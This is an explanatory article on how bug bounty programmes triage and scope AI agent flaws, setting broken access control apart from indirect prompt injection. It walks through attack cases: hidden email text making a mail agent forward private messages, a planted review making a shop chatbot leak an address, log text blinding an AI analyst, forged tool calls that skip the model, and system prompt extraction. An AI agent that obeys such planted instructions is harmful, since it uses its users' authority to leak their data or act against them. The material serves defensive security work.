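# Broken access control and agent hijacking in bug bounty programmes for AI applications

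## Bug bounties, AI agents and broken access control

A bug bounty programme is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for reports of security flaws that meet published rules. Software companies have run such programmes since the 1990s, mostly for ordinary flaws in websites, apps and servers. Some now also pay for reports of a newer kind of flaw, which lets an attacker trick an AI agent (a language model connected to tools so that it can act) into using data or powers it should not. Often the attacker only needs to put text in a web page or an email.

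Many organisations accept vulnerability reports but don't pay for them. They publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders where to send a report, what they may test and what reply to expect. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, made such policies compulsory for federal civilian agencies in its *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020). Each agency had to list the systems in scope and the testing it allowed, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who acted in good faith, a promise known as safe harbour. Bounties were optional, and CISA suggested that agencies state explicitly that they would not pay reporters.

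CISA expected that a reward might attract people who would never otherwise look for vulnerabilities, but that it might also bring more poor reports. A bounty programme therefore has more to set up. *VDP vs BBP*, a short guide from HackerOne, which runs programmes for other firms, includes a bounty structure and response targets in its list of requirements. Paying can also give a programme some control over publication. CISA forbade agencies to restrict what reporters disclose, beyond asking for a reasonable delay, whereas a researcher who wants a bounty through HackerOne must keep the finding confidential until the programme approves its release.

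### Broken access control

Broken access control is a failure to enforce limits on what each user may read, change or do. *Insecure direct object references (IDOR)*, a lesson from PortSwigger, which makes security-testing tools, describes a typical case. A customer logs in to a website, opens an account page whose web address contains a customer number, changes the number and sends the request again. If the server looks up the new number without checking that the record belongs to the logged-in customer, it returns somebody else's account.

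Broken access control is an old and very common flaw. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks web application risks every few years, again put it first in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). On average, 3.73% of the applications that contributors tested had at least one of the forty weaknesses in the category. Cryptographic failures were slightly more common (3.80%) but came fourth. OWASP also weighs how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much harm follows.

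*Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, released in July 2023 by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and two US agencies, says broken access control persists because every use case is different, so no simple library or security function can supply the check. Developers have to build it into each request that touches sensitive data, while attackers can search for missing checks with automated tools. In 2019, a flaw of this type exposed more than 800 million personal financial files at a US company.

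This kind of flaw is easy for a bounty programme to judge, though. Anyone with two test accounts can repeat the request and get the same result every time. After the repair, they can send it again to check that the server refuses it.

### One report, from submission to disclosure

Under HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide*, a researcher who reports the customer-number flaw can earn a bounty only if the finding is reproducible, previously unknown and in scope, meaning that the programme's rules cover both the product and the kind of flaw. A good report numbers its steps, names the user roles involved, and compares the expected result with the actual one.

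The next step is triage, which means checking, reproducing, classifying and rating incoming reports. *HackerOne Process*, a public runbook from GitLab, describes this work in unusual detail. Developers use GitLab's platform to store and build code. HackerOne's analysts review reports first and pass valid ones to GitLab's security engineers. Many reports go no further than triage because they are out of scope, describe intended behaviour or repeat something GitLab already knew. GitLab normally pays nothing for a duplicate, but if it demonstrates a worse impact than the original report, GitLab pays the second researcher the difference. For a permissions flaw like this one, the engineers also look for similar gaps in the product's other interfaces.

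They try to reproduce the flaw before they involve the product team, and the runbook is frank about why. Without steps that reliably trigger a flaw, engineers will struggle to find its cause, to propose a meaningful repair, or to verify that the repair works. Microsoft allows up to two US business days for initial triage, and then anything from a few days to two weeks for reproduction and assessment. (GitLab, HackerOne and Microsoft leave these guides undated, and such rules change often.)

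GitLab rates severity with CVSS, a standard formula that turns a set of choices about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. The choices cover how the attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a victim has to do anything, whether the damage spreads to other components, and how far the flaw harms the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. With the customer-number flaw, the attacker works over the network, with little difficulty, from an ordinary account and without any help from the victim, and can read all the records but not change them. Version 3.1 of the formula gives this flaw a score of 6.5. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels version 3 scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium. If the attacker could also change the records, the score would rise to 8.1, which is high.

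The score largely determines the payment. At GitLab, one colleague must approve an award for a low or medium flaw, and two must approve an award for a high or critical one. For anything above low, GitLab normally pays part of the award at triage and the rest when the fix ships, though it may pay an approved award early if 30 days pass without a fix. HackerOne's guide is less clear on timing. In its timetable, bounties arrive about two weeks after submission, but according to its text, programmes typically pay once they have confirmed and resolved the flaw.

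A valid report does not always lead to a fix. Microsoft sends flaws it rates important or critical to its engineers and closes low and moderate cases at that point. The researcher's portal then shows the closed cases as "Complete", even though the flaws may not have been fixed. When engineers do work on a fix, developing it is usually the longest stage.

Once the fix is out, the vendor may publish an advisory, which is a public notice of the flaw, the versions it affects and what users should do. The flaw may also receive a CVE ID, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* defines as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability. The CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that the ID lets security staff in different organisations be sure they mean the same flaw when they decide what to fix first. GitLab waits 90 days after the patch before making the details public, while Microsoft lets researchers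 discuss them once it has released the fix and closed the case. A programme on HackerOne chooses one of three disclosure settings. Under the most open, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days of a request unless somebody refuses. The second requires the programme's explicit approval, and the third rules out disclosure.

### How an agent acts

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, offers a working definition of an agent as a system that pursues a goal for its user by calling on outside tools. The language model in such a system only reads and produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the actions, holds the permissions and asks the user for approval where the designers built in that step.

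When a user asks an assistant that manages a mailbox to summarise the morning's messages, the harness first assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model processes before producing its next output. This context contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. The model then emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search for today's mail. The harness checks the call against its permissions, runs it with the user's mail credentials, and adds the returned messages to the context. The model then either emits another tool call or writes the summary. On a big task, this loop may repeat hundreds of times.

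When an agent uses the mailbox owner's credentials, the mail server receives a valid login and cannot check whether the owner wanted that particular action. Some agents instead run under a company-wide service account, which may have access to far more than any single user does.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in late 2024, standardises the links between a harness and its tools. A tool's provider runs an MCP server that lists the available tools, each with a description in plain language, and any harness that supports the protocol can call them. Microsoft's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, describes MCP as the de facto standard in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) and counts 99 CVEs for MCP-related software in 2025. The protocol lets users grant or refuse access to particular tools,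 but the Frontier Model Forum points out that this protection depends on how carefully developers implement it. Tool descriptions also go into the model's context, so a malicious provider can hide instructions in them.

### Prompt injection

Hidden instructions work because models do not clearly separate the instructions they should trust from the data they should only process. An attack that exploits this weakness is called prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious text, while in indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in content that the agent will read on someone else's behalf, such as a web page, a document or the output of a tool.

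The mailbox assistant shows how the indirect kind works. A stranger sends an email containing hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the stranger's address. When the owner asks for the usual summary, the harness fetches the new mail, the hidden instructions enter the context, and the model emits a call to the "send" tool. The harness runs the call with the owner's credentials, so the mail server correctly accepts it. The attacker never logs in. Unlike in the customer-number case, where the server skipped a check, every check here can pass and the private mail still leaves, because the assistant uses the owner's authority on the attacker's behalf. Older security writing calls such a program a "confused deputy".

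This theft works only if the agent can read mail from strangers, access private messages and send mail out. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". The Frontier Model Forum discusses a proposal never to let an agent have all three, which would stop the theft but also rule out much of what people want a mail assistant for.

A jailbreak, often confused with prompt injection, is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to produce output its rules forbid, such as instructions for making a weapon. The user is the attacker, and the attack need not involve anyone's mailbox. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, since in both the user is trying to override the developer's rules. Indirect injection is easier to distinguish because the user is usually the victim.

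Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed fragments of database commands into web forms and badly written sites ran them. Engineers found a dependable remedy, which was to send the command and the user's data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. The developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the same computation processes all of them. Developers can mark where each part begins, and some train their models to rank the developer's instructions above text from third parties. But that ranking is a learned tendency, and an attacker who can try many wordings needs it to fail only once. A model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in data, because a user who asks an agent to deal with a colleague's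 email wants it to act on what the colleague wrote.

Kai Greshake and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in their 2023 paper *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. Three years later, after twelve months of attacking deployed agents, Microsoft's red team still found planted content the most reliable way to compromise them. Some of those attacks began with outside input and ended in stolen data without any human action after the agent had started.

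Bounty programmes have to change how they handle reports when a flaw lies partly in a model's behaviour. If the mailbox theft were reported to the same queue as the customer-number flaw, the engineer on duty might find no missing check in the code. The researcher's email might work on three attempts out of ten, and on none after the vendor updates the model. CVSS has a field for how difficult an attack is, but none for how often it succeeds against a model. A reworded email may still work after the update, and its author will want to know whether it counts as a new finding or a duplicate.

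## Telling a missing permission check from a hijacked agent or a bad output

A report titled "prompt injection" can describe a server that skips a permission check, an assistant that mails private data to a stranger, or a chatbot that somebody has talked into swearing. These problems go to different teams and need different repairs, and the swearing may not be a security problem at all. So before a triager can decide whether a report repeats an earlier one, they have to work out what kind of flaw it describes. Four questions will usually settle that:

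1. Who wrote the instruction that led to the action?
2. Whose authority did the system use to carry it out?
3. Which check should have refused?
4. Who, other than the attacker, suffered harm?

The question about the check matters most to engineers, because they have to build or repair that check. Asking about harm filters out reports in which an attacker has only manipulated their own chat session.

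An imaginary online shop has a chatbot that talks to logged-in customers. The chatbot has tools that look up an order by number, read product reviews and send messages to sellers. The order-lookup tool queries a separate order service, which returns the items ordered, the price and the delivery address.

### A lookup that never checks the owner

An attacker logs in with an ordinary account and asks the chatbot about another customer's order number. The model makes a normal lookup call. The chatbot queries the order service under the shop's account, which can read every order. The service returns the other customer's address without checking which customer is asking.

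The attacker openly asked the chatbot for another customer's order, and the system used the shop's authority to retrieve it. The order service should have refused the request, but it returned the record and exposed the customer's address. This is ordinary broken access control. The shop's engineers can confirm this by sending the same lookup directly to the order service, without the model. If the service returns the same record, retraining the model or rewording its instructions won't fix the flaw.

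Meta paid $10,000 for a report of a missing permission check in Meta AI, its assistant and image generator. Sandeep (2025), in *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts*, explains that each set of generated images had an identifier, and that Meta's server never checked whether the identifier in an editing request belonged to the logged-in user. Anyone who supplied another user's identifier got back that person's images and the prompt behind them, without having to trick the model. Sandeep, who founded the security firm AppSecure, reported the flaw on 26 December 2024. Meta, which found no evidence of abuse, deployed a temporary fix on 24 January 2025 and confirmed the full fix three months later.

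A chatbot can make a missing permission check harder to recognise. *As Strong as Your Weakest Parameter*, by the security firm Praetorian, describes an internal assistant whose developers had added defences against revealing past conversations. When testers supplied other people's account IDs, the assistant summarised those people's chats, including personal details. The testers had worded their request with some care, so a triager might well have filed it as prompt injection. But Praetorian points out that testing for prompt injection would never have revealed the underlying flaw, which was that the system did not check that the account ID belonged to the person asking.

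### Tool calls that no model made

Suppose the shop's developers leave the order service as it is and rely on the model, which has standing instructions to look up only the customer's own orders and always follows them. An attacker skips the conversation and sends the chatbot's server a message that already contains a tool call in the model's format. The harness treats the tool call as the model's output and runs it.

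This time the attacker wrote the tool call directly, instead of a request that a model might have refused. The call again ran with the shop's authority. The harness should have verified that the call came from the model, and the order service should still have checked who owned the orders. With an ownership check, the forged call would have returned only the attacker's own orders, and a report about it would show little harm.

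Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi found flaws of this type in products from AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google and Vercel, and presented them as "CoreBreak" at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the model never ran in several of the attacks, so system prompts, content filters and other safeguards around it had no effect. The prerequisites for an attack differed considerably between the three companies.

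An attacker needed a valid login to exploit a flaw in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for agents. If the last message in a request contained a tool call, the service could run the named tool without running the model. According to AWS's bulletin, *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the attacker could use only the tools the customer had set up for that agent. The flaw scored 8.6 under CVSS 4.0. By 31 July AWS had changed its servers to reject such calls, and customers had nothing to install.

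Google's Agent Development Kit lets developers mark a tool as needing a person's confirmation, but a flaw let an attacker who could insert events into the session history forge that confirmation. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), the software did not check that the tool belonged to the agent, that it needed confirmation, or that the confirmed inputs matched the original call. Version 2.5.0, released on 16 July, added those checks and closed a related path that let a user's message carry a tool call. The second path has no CVE because it affected only an optional mode, so a customer who tracks flaws by CVE would miss it.

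To exploit the flaw in Vercel's software, an attacker first needed code running inside the sandbox, the isolated environment where a coding agent works. A malicious software package could provide that code. A relay passed tool requests from the sandbox to the machine outside, and it accepted them from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper program. Malicious code could include that path in its own command line. Vercel's fix, published on 10 July, accepts a request only if it matches a one-time authorisation for a call the model made.

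AWS fixed its managed service but not Strands, the open-source agent toolkit that the researchers say the service is built on. On 5 August The Hacker News found that the Python version of Strands still ran a tool call in the last message without calling the model. A contributor had proposed removing this shortcut in April, but the proposal was closed in June without being merged. AWS told the researchers that the behaviour was the customer's responsibility, and it changed the documentation. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* now tells developers to build the message history from their own application and never from input that a caller can influence. For customers who run their own agent code on AgentCore, outside the managed harness, trackr.live's *CoreBreak* quotes AWS as offering "no server-side protection" against such input.

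AWS's decision is reasonable, because the shortcut lets an agent resume interrupted work and a toolkit can't distinguish a message from the application's own storage from one sent by a stranger. But developers who miss that page of the documentation may not realise they need to add a check. If the shop's chatbot passes customers' messages straight into Strands, the report should go to the shop, which is responsible for adding the missing check.

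### Planted text and the confused deputy

Suppose the shop has made both repairs. The order service returns only the logged-in customer's orders, and the harness runs only calls that the model produced. An attacker writes a product review containing hidden instructions. When a customer asks the chatbot whether the product is any good, the chatbot reads the review, and the model emits two calls. One looks up the customer's latest order, and the other sends the delivery address to a seller account the attacker controls.

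The attacker wrote the instruction, but the system used the customer's authority to carry it out, and the customer was harmed. The ownership check correctly passed, since the customer does own the order. It is harder to say which check should have stopped the attack. The chatbot could have asked the customer before sending anything, or the harness could have blocked order details from going to a seller not involved in the order, but the shop had built neither check.

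EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim made public in June 2025, similarly let attackers use planted text to make the assistant leak private data. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May, an Aim executive told Fortune (2025). A GitLab flaw from October 2026 shows why the question about authority is worth asking separately. According to a record in GCVE, a vulnerability database, a logged-in user could insert content into an AI agent's instructions and trigger commands that GitLab's software attributed to other users, so an investigator working from the logs might have started with the wrong person.

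The term "confused deputy", for a program misled in this way, goes back to an incident in the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Users could run the compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in a system directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

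Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's permissions, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file cannot supply one for that file.

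This is almost the same as the shop's missing ownership check. The attacker names something they aren't allowed to access, and a program with wider authority fetches it for them. Passing the customer's own permissions through to the order service fixes the problem, much as Hardy's capabilities do.

The planted review fits Hardy's case less closely. Like the compiler, the chatbot may have been safe until somebody gave it one more power, here the ability to send messages. But Hardy's user ran the compiler personally, and the compiler did the job the user asked for with the wrong permission. The review's author never talks to the chatbot, and changes the job itself. Capabilities would not be enough to stop that, because the customer has properly given the chatbot access to both the order and the messaging tool, and a misled model can combine the two.

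David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar distinction in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. The article argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable" and they can only reduce the risk and the damage. It recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The shop's chatbot would then lose access to orders and messages while it reads reviews. This is close to Hardy's idea, except that the harness has to keep the two authorities apart because the model can't. The drawback is that a customer could no longer ask, in a single request, whether the kettle they ordered last week is affected by the fault that reviewers complain about.

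### When only the answer changes

If a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to answer in pirate slang or insult the shop, the result is a bad output. The customer wrote the instruction, so this isn't a hijacking. The chatbot also called no tool and used nobody's data, so there was nothing for a permission check to refuse. If only the customer sees the answer, nobody else is harmed. The shop may still want to hear about it as a content problem.

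As early as August 2023, Microsoft (2023) put a manipulated response out of scope if only the attacker sees it, and promised a higher severity if the response reaches other users or feeds into decisions that affect them. The current severity guide from Microsoft (undated) similarly rates prompt injection by whether the attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. It gives no severity for influencing the output alone, and Microsoft assesses content problems separately.

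A change in a chatbot's wording can still hurt someone else. A planted review that made the chatbot recommend one seller's goods to every shopper would mislead them all without exposing any private data. Researchers at Microsoft found a similar practice already in use, with more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button sends the user's own assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The company wrote the instruction and the user gets the biased advice, but the only obvious candidate for a missing check is one on what may enter the assistant's memory. Whether such a report earns a bounty depends on the programme's rules on misleading output.

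### Is prompt injection itself the vulnerability?

People who agree on these facts still disagree about where the vulnerability lies when planted text hijacks an agent. Joseph Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (2025) that about 95% of the time the injection only delivers the attack, and the vulnerability is whatever the application then lets the model do. He gives the example of an email assistant with three flaws. Planted text can make it display an image whose web address carries the user's data, send an email to the attacker, or fetch a page from the attacker's site. Each flaw needs its own fix. Developers can load images only from trusted sites, ask the user before any email is sent, and let the assistant fetch only addresses the user supplied. Some programmes treat such reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, which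 costs researchers money and leads developers to fix the wrong things first.

Replying to Thacker in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) holds that the model's inability to tell instructions from data is itself a vulnerability, because attackers can exploit it and it adds to the system's total risk. SQL injection, an old attack on databases, also comes from mixing commands with data, and people call it a vulnerability, not just a delivery route. Miessler also worries that engineers who regard injection as an unavoidable background risk may stop looking for designs that remove it. He compares this to protecting the Pope, who has to walk among crowds. A security team that still counts the crowd as a vulnerability might think of using a body double.

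The comparison with databases is the weaker part of this case. David C calls it dangerous because SQL injection has a reliable fix, and engineers may expect prompt injection to have one too. Miessler accepts that prompt injection has no such fix and concludes that it is the worse of the two. The argument is therefore about whether a weakness that nobody can patch should count as a vulnerability. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had already argued that it should not. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (Bargury, 2025) treats each successful injection as a demonstration of the vendor's design choice to trade safety for power. In Bargury's view, announcing that one has been "fixed" gives users false comfort, because another wording often works the same day.

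Thacker's position is more useful for a bounty programme, and Miessler partly concedes this. Miessler writes that bounty programmes exist to deal with specific problems, so a report to one should demonstrate an attack and its impact. An engineer can also add a missing approval step and then test it.

But Thacker admits an exception. Suppose an AI analyst reads security logs and raises the alarm, and an attacker plants text in the logs that makes it ignore a real break-in. There is no tool to restrict and no outgoing message to approve. A person could review everything the analyst reads, but then there would be little point in having it. No practical check is missing, so the flaw is the injection itself.

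Vendors sometimes answer that question by pointing to a check that already exists. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* concerns a 2025 report that a file's name could carry instructions into a coding assistant. The vendor said this was not a security issue because "Workspace Trust", a feature that asks developers whether they trust a folder, should deal with it. That is a fair answer only if developers understand that trusting a folder also lets its file names steer the assistant.

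### Where each case is filed

Four public classifications offer labels for these cases. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) launched OWASP's list for agents in December 2025. The list's ten entries, ASI01 to ASI10, mostly describe what an attacker does to an agent or through it. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue run by the non-profit MITRE, sorts flaws by their root cause in the product. Microsoft's red team classifies the failures it expects or sees in agents, and added seven categories in June 2026. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, has a taxonomy for rating incoming reports. Its *Defining and Prioritizing AI Vulnerabilities for Security Testing* introduced version 1.12 of the taxonomy, which gave AI applications their own category, with entries including prompt injection and excessive agency.

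None of these bodies has ruled on the shop's chatbot, so the table gives the nearest entries.

| What happens at the shop | OWASP agentic list | CWE | Microsoft, June 2026 | Bugcrowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order service never checks the owner | No close match; ASI03 (identity and privilege abuse) is nearest | CWE-639 (access through a key the user controls) | None of the seven new categories | Broken access control |
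| A forged tool call skips the model | ASI03 | CWE-863 (incorrect authorisation) for Google and Vercel; CWE-1287 (input validation) for AWS | None of the seven; an older category, bypass of human approval, fits Google's case | Broken access control, under privilege escalation |
| A planted review hijacks the chatbot | ASI01 (agent goal hijack) | CWE-1427 (prompt injection), with a caveat | Cross-domain prompt injection or goal hijacking | Prompt injection or excessive agency |
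| Only the wording changes | No close match | CWE-1427 | None of the seven | Prompt injection, if anything |

A missing permission check belongs with ordinary web flaws, even when it exposes prompts, as it did at Meta. Lists of agent vulnerabilities have no natural category for it, so a triager who consults only those lists will be tempted to force it into one that doesn't fit.

The planted review, by contrast, fits too many categories. Bugcrowd's two entries reproduce the dispute between Miessler and Thacker, since one describes how the attack gets in and the other describes the excessive power behind it. OWASP's goal hijack covers any redirection of an agent through injected instructions. Microsoft uses almost the same name only when the planted instructions look like part of the legitimate task. OWASP's own classification is not entirely consistent. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put EchoLeak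 under goal hijack but an attack on GitHub's MCP server under supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), although that attack also began with planted text, in a public issue report.

Sources also differ in where they apply the term "confused deputy". According to Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, OWASP mentions it under identity and privilege abuse, in connection with agents that trust one another. Microsoft uses the comparison for a similar case, in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions. David C applies it to prompt injection in general.

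MITRE's *CWE-1427* defines prompt injection as a failure to build prompts so that the model can tell user input from the developer's directions. It classifies prompt injection as a kind of command injection, though David C warns against treating the two as similar. MITRE also cautions that indirect injection and jailbreaking may have a different root cause and need a different entry, but vendors use CWE-1427 for indirect injection anyway. The entry also covers behaviour that Microsoft would treat as a content problem at most, such as MITRE's first example, in which an attacker persuades a chatbot to write pirate verse.

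Classifications also differ on whether revealing a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, is a vulnerability. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck assigned a CVE to a product whose chat assistant could be made to reveal its system prompt. It is one of 29 CVEs that CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists under CWE-1427. Microsoft's severity guide states that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability. Yet Microsoft's red team listed the disclosure of an agent's internals, including the structure of its system prompt, among its seven new failure modes, because many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on such details. Microsoft's two positions are compatible if disclosure is treated as a step in an attack rather than a finding that earns a reward by itself, but a researcher who has read only the red team's list could easily expect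 a payment.

Labels can vary even within one company. Between 31 July and 6 August 2026, AWS published three bulletins about ready-made tools for Strands agents, and all three flaws came from letting the model fill in a sensitive setting. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) concerns a web-request tool that let the model choose a proxy, although the operator had limited which sites could receive a credential. AWS called this incorrect authorisation. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) describes a flaw that let the model switch off human approval for operating system commands, which AWS called prompt injection. AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) covers memory tools that let the model choose whose stored memories to open. AWS called this insecure direct object reference, the name for the customer-number flaw. Asking about the missing check gives the same answer each time, that the tool should never have taken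 the setting from the model. A search of the titles for "prompt injection" would find only one of the three bulletins.

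## Writing the scope

A programme's scope determines whether a researcher gets paid for hijacking an agent. For an ordinary website, the scope can be little more than a list of web addresses and a list of excluded flaws. For an agent, it also has to define which consequences count and who must suffer them, because almost anyone can get a language model to produce something strange.

### The 2023 rules

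Google and Microsoft wrote rules for reporting AI vulnerabilities in 2023. Microsoft ruled out reports of responses that only the attacker sees in August, and on 12 October it launched the bounty programme that now covers Copilot, its consumer assistant. Google (2023) followed two weeks later with a table of attacks it would and would not pay for.

Google accepted a prompt injection if the victim couldn't see it and it changed the victim's account or assets. It also accepted injections into tools whose output was used in decisions directly affecting users. A leaked system prompt qualified only if it contained sensitive information. Google rejected jailbreaks and false statements in a user's own session, and anything harmful that people could already do with other tools. Neither entry on prompt injection mentioned reading private data, so the mailbox theft would have qualified only as a change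 to the account or under a general entry for any valid security or abuse issue.

These criteria belonged to Google's Abuse VRP (vulnerability reward program, Google's term for a bug bounty). Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when somebody uses it in an unexpected way. Such risks often come with the feature, so the usual remedy is to add protection and leave the feature running, which suits a mail assistant fairly well.

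In the first year, researchers sent Google more than 140 reports about generative AI, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six led a product team to act, which was close to the rate across Google's other programmes. But many researchers found issues outside the scope, particularly jailbreaks, and kept asking Google to widen it.

### What Google excludes, and what it pays for

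Google moved its AI rules into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two Google staff members admitting that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear". The new rules made the scope much clearer but also caused a new misunderstanding.

OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples of qualifying bugs. One is an injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The other is an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, which Google calls a "rogue action". Yet SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* both reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope. A researcher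 who took this literally would never report the mailbox theft to Google, even though it is almost identical to the first example.

The confusion comes from using "prompt injection" for two different attacks. Google justifies the exclusion by saying that a bounty programme is the wrong way to handle "content-related issues". That reason applies to jailbreaks and direct injection, where users make the model misbehave in their own sessions. It doesn't apply to indirect injection that steals a victim's data or acts on a victim's account, and Google pays for reports of both. SecurityWeek lists these two harms as in scope a few paragraphs below its statement about prompt injection.

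The 2025 rules also cover some harms that weren't in the 2023 table, such as lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment. This category is probably the closest match for "Summarize with AI" buttons that plant a company's name in an assistant's memory. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an issue belongs in the AI programme only if interaction with a generative model is an integral part of it. If an attacker can fetch another customer's order without the model, the flaw presumably belongs in one of Google's ordinary programmes.

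Google sorts its products into three tiers. The top tier contains the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps, and core Workspace applications such as Gmail and Drive. Chrome has a separate bounty programme, which gained reward categories for AI features, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. eWeek's *Google Offers $20K Bounty for Chrome AI Security Breach* links these rewards to the browser's defences against prompt injection.

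### Safety or security at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, alongside its existing Security Bug Bounty. The safety programme accepts reports of agent hijacking in OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Agent and similar products. A report qualifies if an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent at least half the time and makes it do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information. Reports of flaws that let users reach features, data or functions beyond their permissions go to the security programme.

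If OpenAI ran the shop's chatbot, the order service's failure to check who owns an order would go to the security programme, and the planted review would go to the safety programme. The forged tool call would most likely go to security, because the attacker bypasses a software check without involving the model. Some reports will contain both kinds of flaw, for example if planted text makes an agent call a tool that its user was never allowed to use. The two teams triage submissions together and can move a report between programmes, so a researcher's wrong choice should still be corrected.

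This arrangement makes practical sense, because an engineer can add a missing permission check in code, whereas fixing a hijacking may also require changes to the model's training. The drawback is that OpenAI describes the safety programme as being for risks that matter "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". Google and Microsoft treat the theft of a user's mail through planted text as a security problem, and the affected user probably would too.

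OpenAI also accepts reports in which one of its agents performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale. Reports of other harmful agent actions must involve plausible and material harm. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds the condition that a clear set of steps must exist to address the issue. A report that an agent sends email without asking its user easily meets this condition, but a report that some wording fools the model may not if the only fix it suggests is better training.

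### Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and Anthropic

Microsoft has written separate rules for its consumer and business assistants. Its *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, covers the consumer assistant on the web, in Edge and Windows, on phones, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. Microsoft began paying for moderate flaws in it in February 2025 and stopped paying for "model manipulation" in September 2025.

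Microsoft's dedicated programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business assistant in which Aim found EchoLeak, ran only from 17 February to 18 March 2026. Only participants in a live hacking event could earn its bounties, and only for important or critical flaws. Microsoft changed the list of exclusions on 4 March. A report that falls outside either programme may still earn an award under Microsoft's standard award policy.

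Meta's general rules in April 2026 covered the meta.ai website but contained little about agents. Meta asked for reports of privacy or security problems in its language models and gave training data extraction as its example. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent with its own cloud computer and connections to services such as the user's email, car or home. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) announced that Meta had opened a previously private bounty programme to anyone. The programme pays up to $130,000 for successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

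No other vendor here makes such a direct offer, and Meta may be able to because of how Muse is designed. The agent runs in an isolated part of its machine, never receives real credentials, and reaches the outside world only through a component it can't override. If those controls work, misleading the model should not be enough to do serious damage. Meta's *Payout guidelines* (August 2026) also list a much lower payout for "prompt smuggling" without defining the term, so a researcher may not know in advance which payout applies.

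Mozilla's 0DIN is unusual because it pays for flaws in other companies' products. In April 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed coding tools such as Cursor, Windsurf and Amazon's Kiro, the browsers Atlas (OpenAI) and Comet (Perplexity), and Microsoft's Copilot. An attack is in scope if prompt injection leads the application to read, write or execute something without authorisation. Attacks that affect only the model's output fall under a separate scope for models. 0DIN also lists Gemini in Google Workspace but marks prompt injection there as "N/A", so those reports are better sent to Google.

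0DIN's test is short, but it doesn't specify a victim. Someone who gets their own coding agent to run a command on their own computer has achieved a kind of execution, and only the word "unauthorized" in the test excludes their report.

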